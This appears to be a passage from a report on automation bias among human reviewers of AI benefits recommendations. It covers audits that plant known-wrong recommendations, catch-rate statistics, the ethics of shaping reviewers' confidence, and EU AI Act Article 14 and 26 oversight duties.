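Supervisors should also check approvals and overrides at the same rate, and treat a wrongful approval as seriously as a wrongful override. When a supervisor returns a file, the reviewer's recorded first answer shows what to discuss. If the reviewer misread the evidence, she may need training. If she read it correctly but then deferred to the automated advice, the supervisor should tell her that her reading was right.

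Managers shouldn't set a target for how often reviewers override automated recommendations. A low target would discourage reviewers from objecting, and a high one would encourage them to object to correct recommendations. Managers should judge reviewers on a long run of decisions and shouldn't punish a reasonable decision because it turned out badly.

None of the intervention experiments varied who was blamed, so the case for this step rests on the earlier reasoning about blame. Reviewers will probably also reject more correct recommendations, so the office has to measure how often they reject correct recommendations as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

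### 6. Audit with recommendations known to be wrong

The office can measure how reliable approvals are by placing wrong recommendations among the real ones and calculating the share of them that reviewers reject, called the catch rate. The test also needs recommendations known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

The test files could be closed claims on which senior staff have agreed the right outcome, with the names changed. The errors should resemble those the system makes. If they are too obvious, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. A staff member outside the review team has to make sure no decision on a test file reaches a claimant. Reviewers should know the audit is under way, but not which files are part of it.

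In a hypothetical audit, a team of reviewers handles 400 test files. The table groups the files by how sure the reviewer was of her first answer.

| | At least 75% sure | Less than 75% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| First answer right | 90 | 60 |
| Recommendation rejected | 80 | 12 |
| Right recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Recommendation approved | 95 | 90 |

Reviewers caught 46% of errors overall, but 80% when they were sure and 12% when they weren't. An office that looked only at the average would think its reviewers caught nearly half the errors on every kind of file.

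Lack of skill explains some of the misses. When reviewers were unsure, they missed 88 wrong recommendations. If all 12 rejections came from reviewers who were right from the start, then reviewers had made the same mistake as the system on 40 of the missed files before seeing its answer, and had given up a right answer on the other 48. Training might help with the 40, while a second reader or a fairer way of assigning blame might help with the 48.

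To see how much an approval tells the office, compare how often reviewers approve right and wrong recommendations:

odds that an approved recommendation is right = odds before review × (share of right ones approved / share of wrong ones approved)

Suppose the system is right on 90% of real files, whether reviewers are sure or unsure of themselves. When they are sure, they approve 95% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, so their approval raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 90% to 97.7%. When they are unsure, they approve 90% of right recommendations and 88% of wrong ones. Their approval then raises the chance only to 90.2%, which gives the office almost no more assurance than issuing these decisions without a reviewer.

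A small audit can easily mislead managers about a reviewer's skill. Suppose an office tests each reviewer with ten wrong recommendations. A reviewer who catches half of all errors on average has about a 5% chance of catching eight or more of the ten. In a team of 20 such reviewers, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will do so, and her manager may mistake her for an expert.

Splitting the results by confidence leaves even fewer files in each group. If a reviewer was unsure about three of the ten files and caught the error in one, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 1% to 91%. For the team's 12 out of 100, the interval is roughly 6% to 20%, which is too narrow if reviewers differ a lot. The office would need about 80 wrong recommendations per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one who catches 80% of errors and one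 who catches 60%.

It should therefore pool results across the team and over several months before judging anyone. At twenty minutes a file, the 400 test files would take about 133 hours. Reviewers may also look harder when they know an audit is running or when errors are more common than usual, so the catch rate on an ordinary day could be lower.

### Should an office try to change reviewers' confidence?

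The steps so far give reviewers accurate information about themselves and let them draw their own conclusions. An office could go further and deliberately encourage or discourage them. Takayanagi and colleagues proposed shaping people's confidence to improve their decisions with AI. This approach is appealing because confidence may be easier to change than skill. Offices already influence confidence through the corrections they send back and the way their software presents advice, so they bear some responsibility for the result.

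The problem with general encouragement is that it affects every file. Suppose, in the earlier example of 160 disagreements, encouragement makes the reviewer give way 20 percentage points less often, whether the system is right or wrong, and discouragement makes her give way 20 points more often.

| | Encouraged | Unchanged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations adopted, out of 90 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
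| Right answers kept, out of 70 | 56 | 42 | 28 |
| Errors left in 1,000 claims | 92 | 88 | 84 |

Encouraging a reviewer makes her catch more of the system's errors, but she also rejects more than half of its useful corrections, so the total number of errors rises. Discouraging her lowers the total because this system is slightly more accurate than she is. A manager who looked only at total errors would have a reason to make reviewers doubt themselves.

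But that manager would weaken the check to gain four correct decisions in 1,000. Suppose an update doubles the system's errors to 200, and the reviewer would decide 140 of those files correctly alone. At the same rates, she would catch 112 of the errors if encouraged and 56 if discouraged. An office usually keeps human reviewers partly in case the system gets worse without anyone noticing, and discouraged reviewers protect least against that.

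Bo and colleagues tested three changes to a language model's advice and found that they reduced over-reliance but generally reduced useful reliance too. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then got the advice in its ordinary form, with a warning to check it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with guidance in place of a direct answer. Only the warning made reliance more appropriate, and only on the logic questions. Leaving out the direct answer made people better at relying on themselves, but they took significantly longer.

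Telling a capable reviewer that she is worse than she is, or a weak one that she is better, is also ethically objectionable, because it deceives employees about their own work and claimants bear the consequences. True information can also lower people's confidence, as it did for Stone and colleagues' blackjack players, but people can check it and argue with it. An office that wants to change confidence should therefore correct particular errors in reviewers' beliefs. If a reviewer is right on 85% of psychiatric claims and thinks she is right on 60%, the office should show her the files, but it has no good reason to also raise her confidence on income records.

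This approach is the most defensible one, but Ma and colleagues' results with feedback give it only weak support.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the benefits office would normally have to comply. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work.

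Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
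- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a stop.

The Act comes closest to requiring a second reader for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. For these systems, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For the benefits office, the competence requirement is a reason to test reviewers before they start, and the authority requirement is hard to reconcile with punishing reviewers only when they override the system.

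These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as benefits decisions, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits decisions, and the second covers AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

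Knowing about automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had been trained in using AI, but those who also got the nudge did better than those who didn't. A written warning helped Bo and colleagues' participants on one kind of question but not the other. Liang and colleagues' hint about how to use the algorithm well made no clear difference.

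A reviewer who knows about automation bias still doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. If this knowledge makes her suspicious of every recommendation, she will defer to the system less often in all her disagreements with it, like the encouraged reviewer in the table. If she already doubts herself, she may conclude that she can't trust her judgment of the system either. The Act does not set a minimum rate for catching errors or explicitly require deployers to test reviewers with known errors, so an office could train its staff about automation bias and still not know whether they would catch an error.
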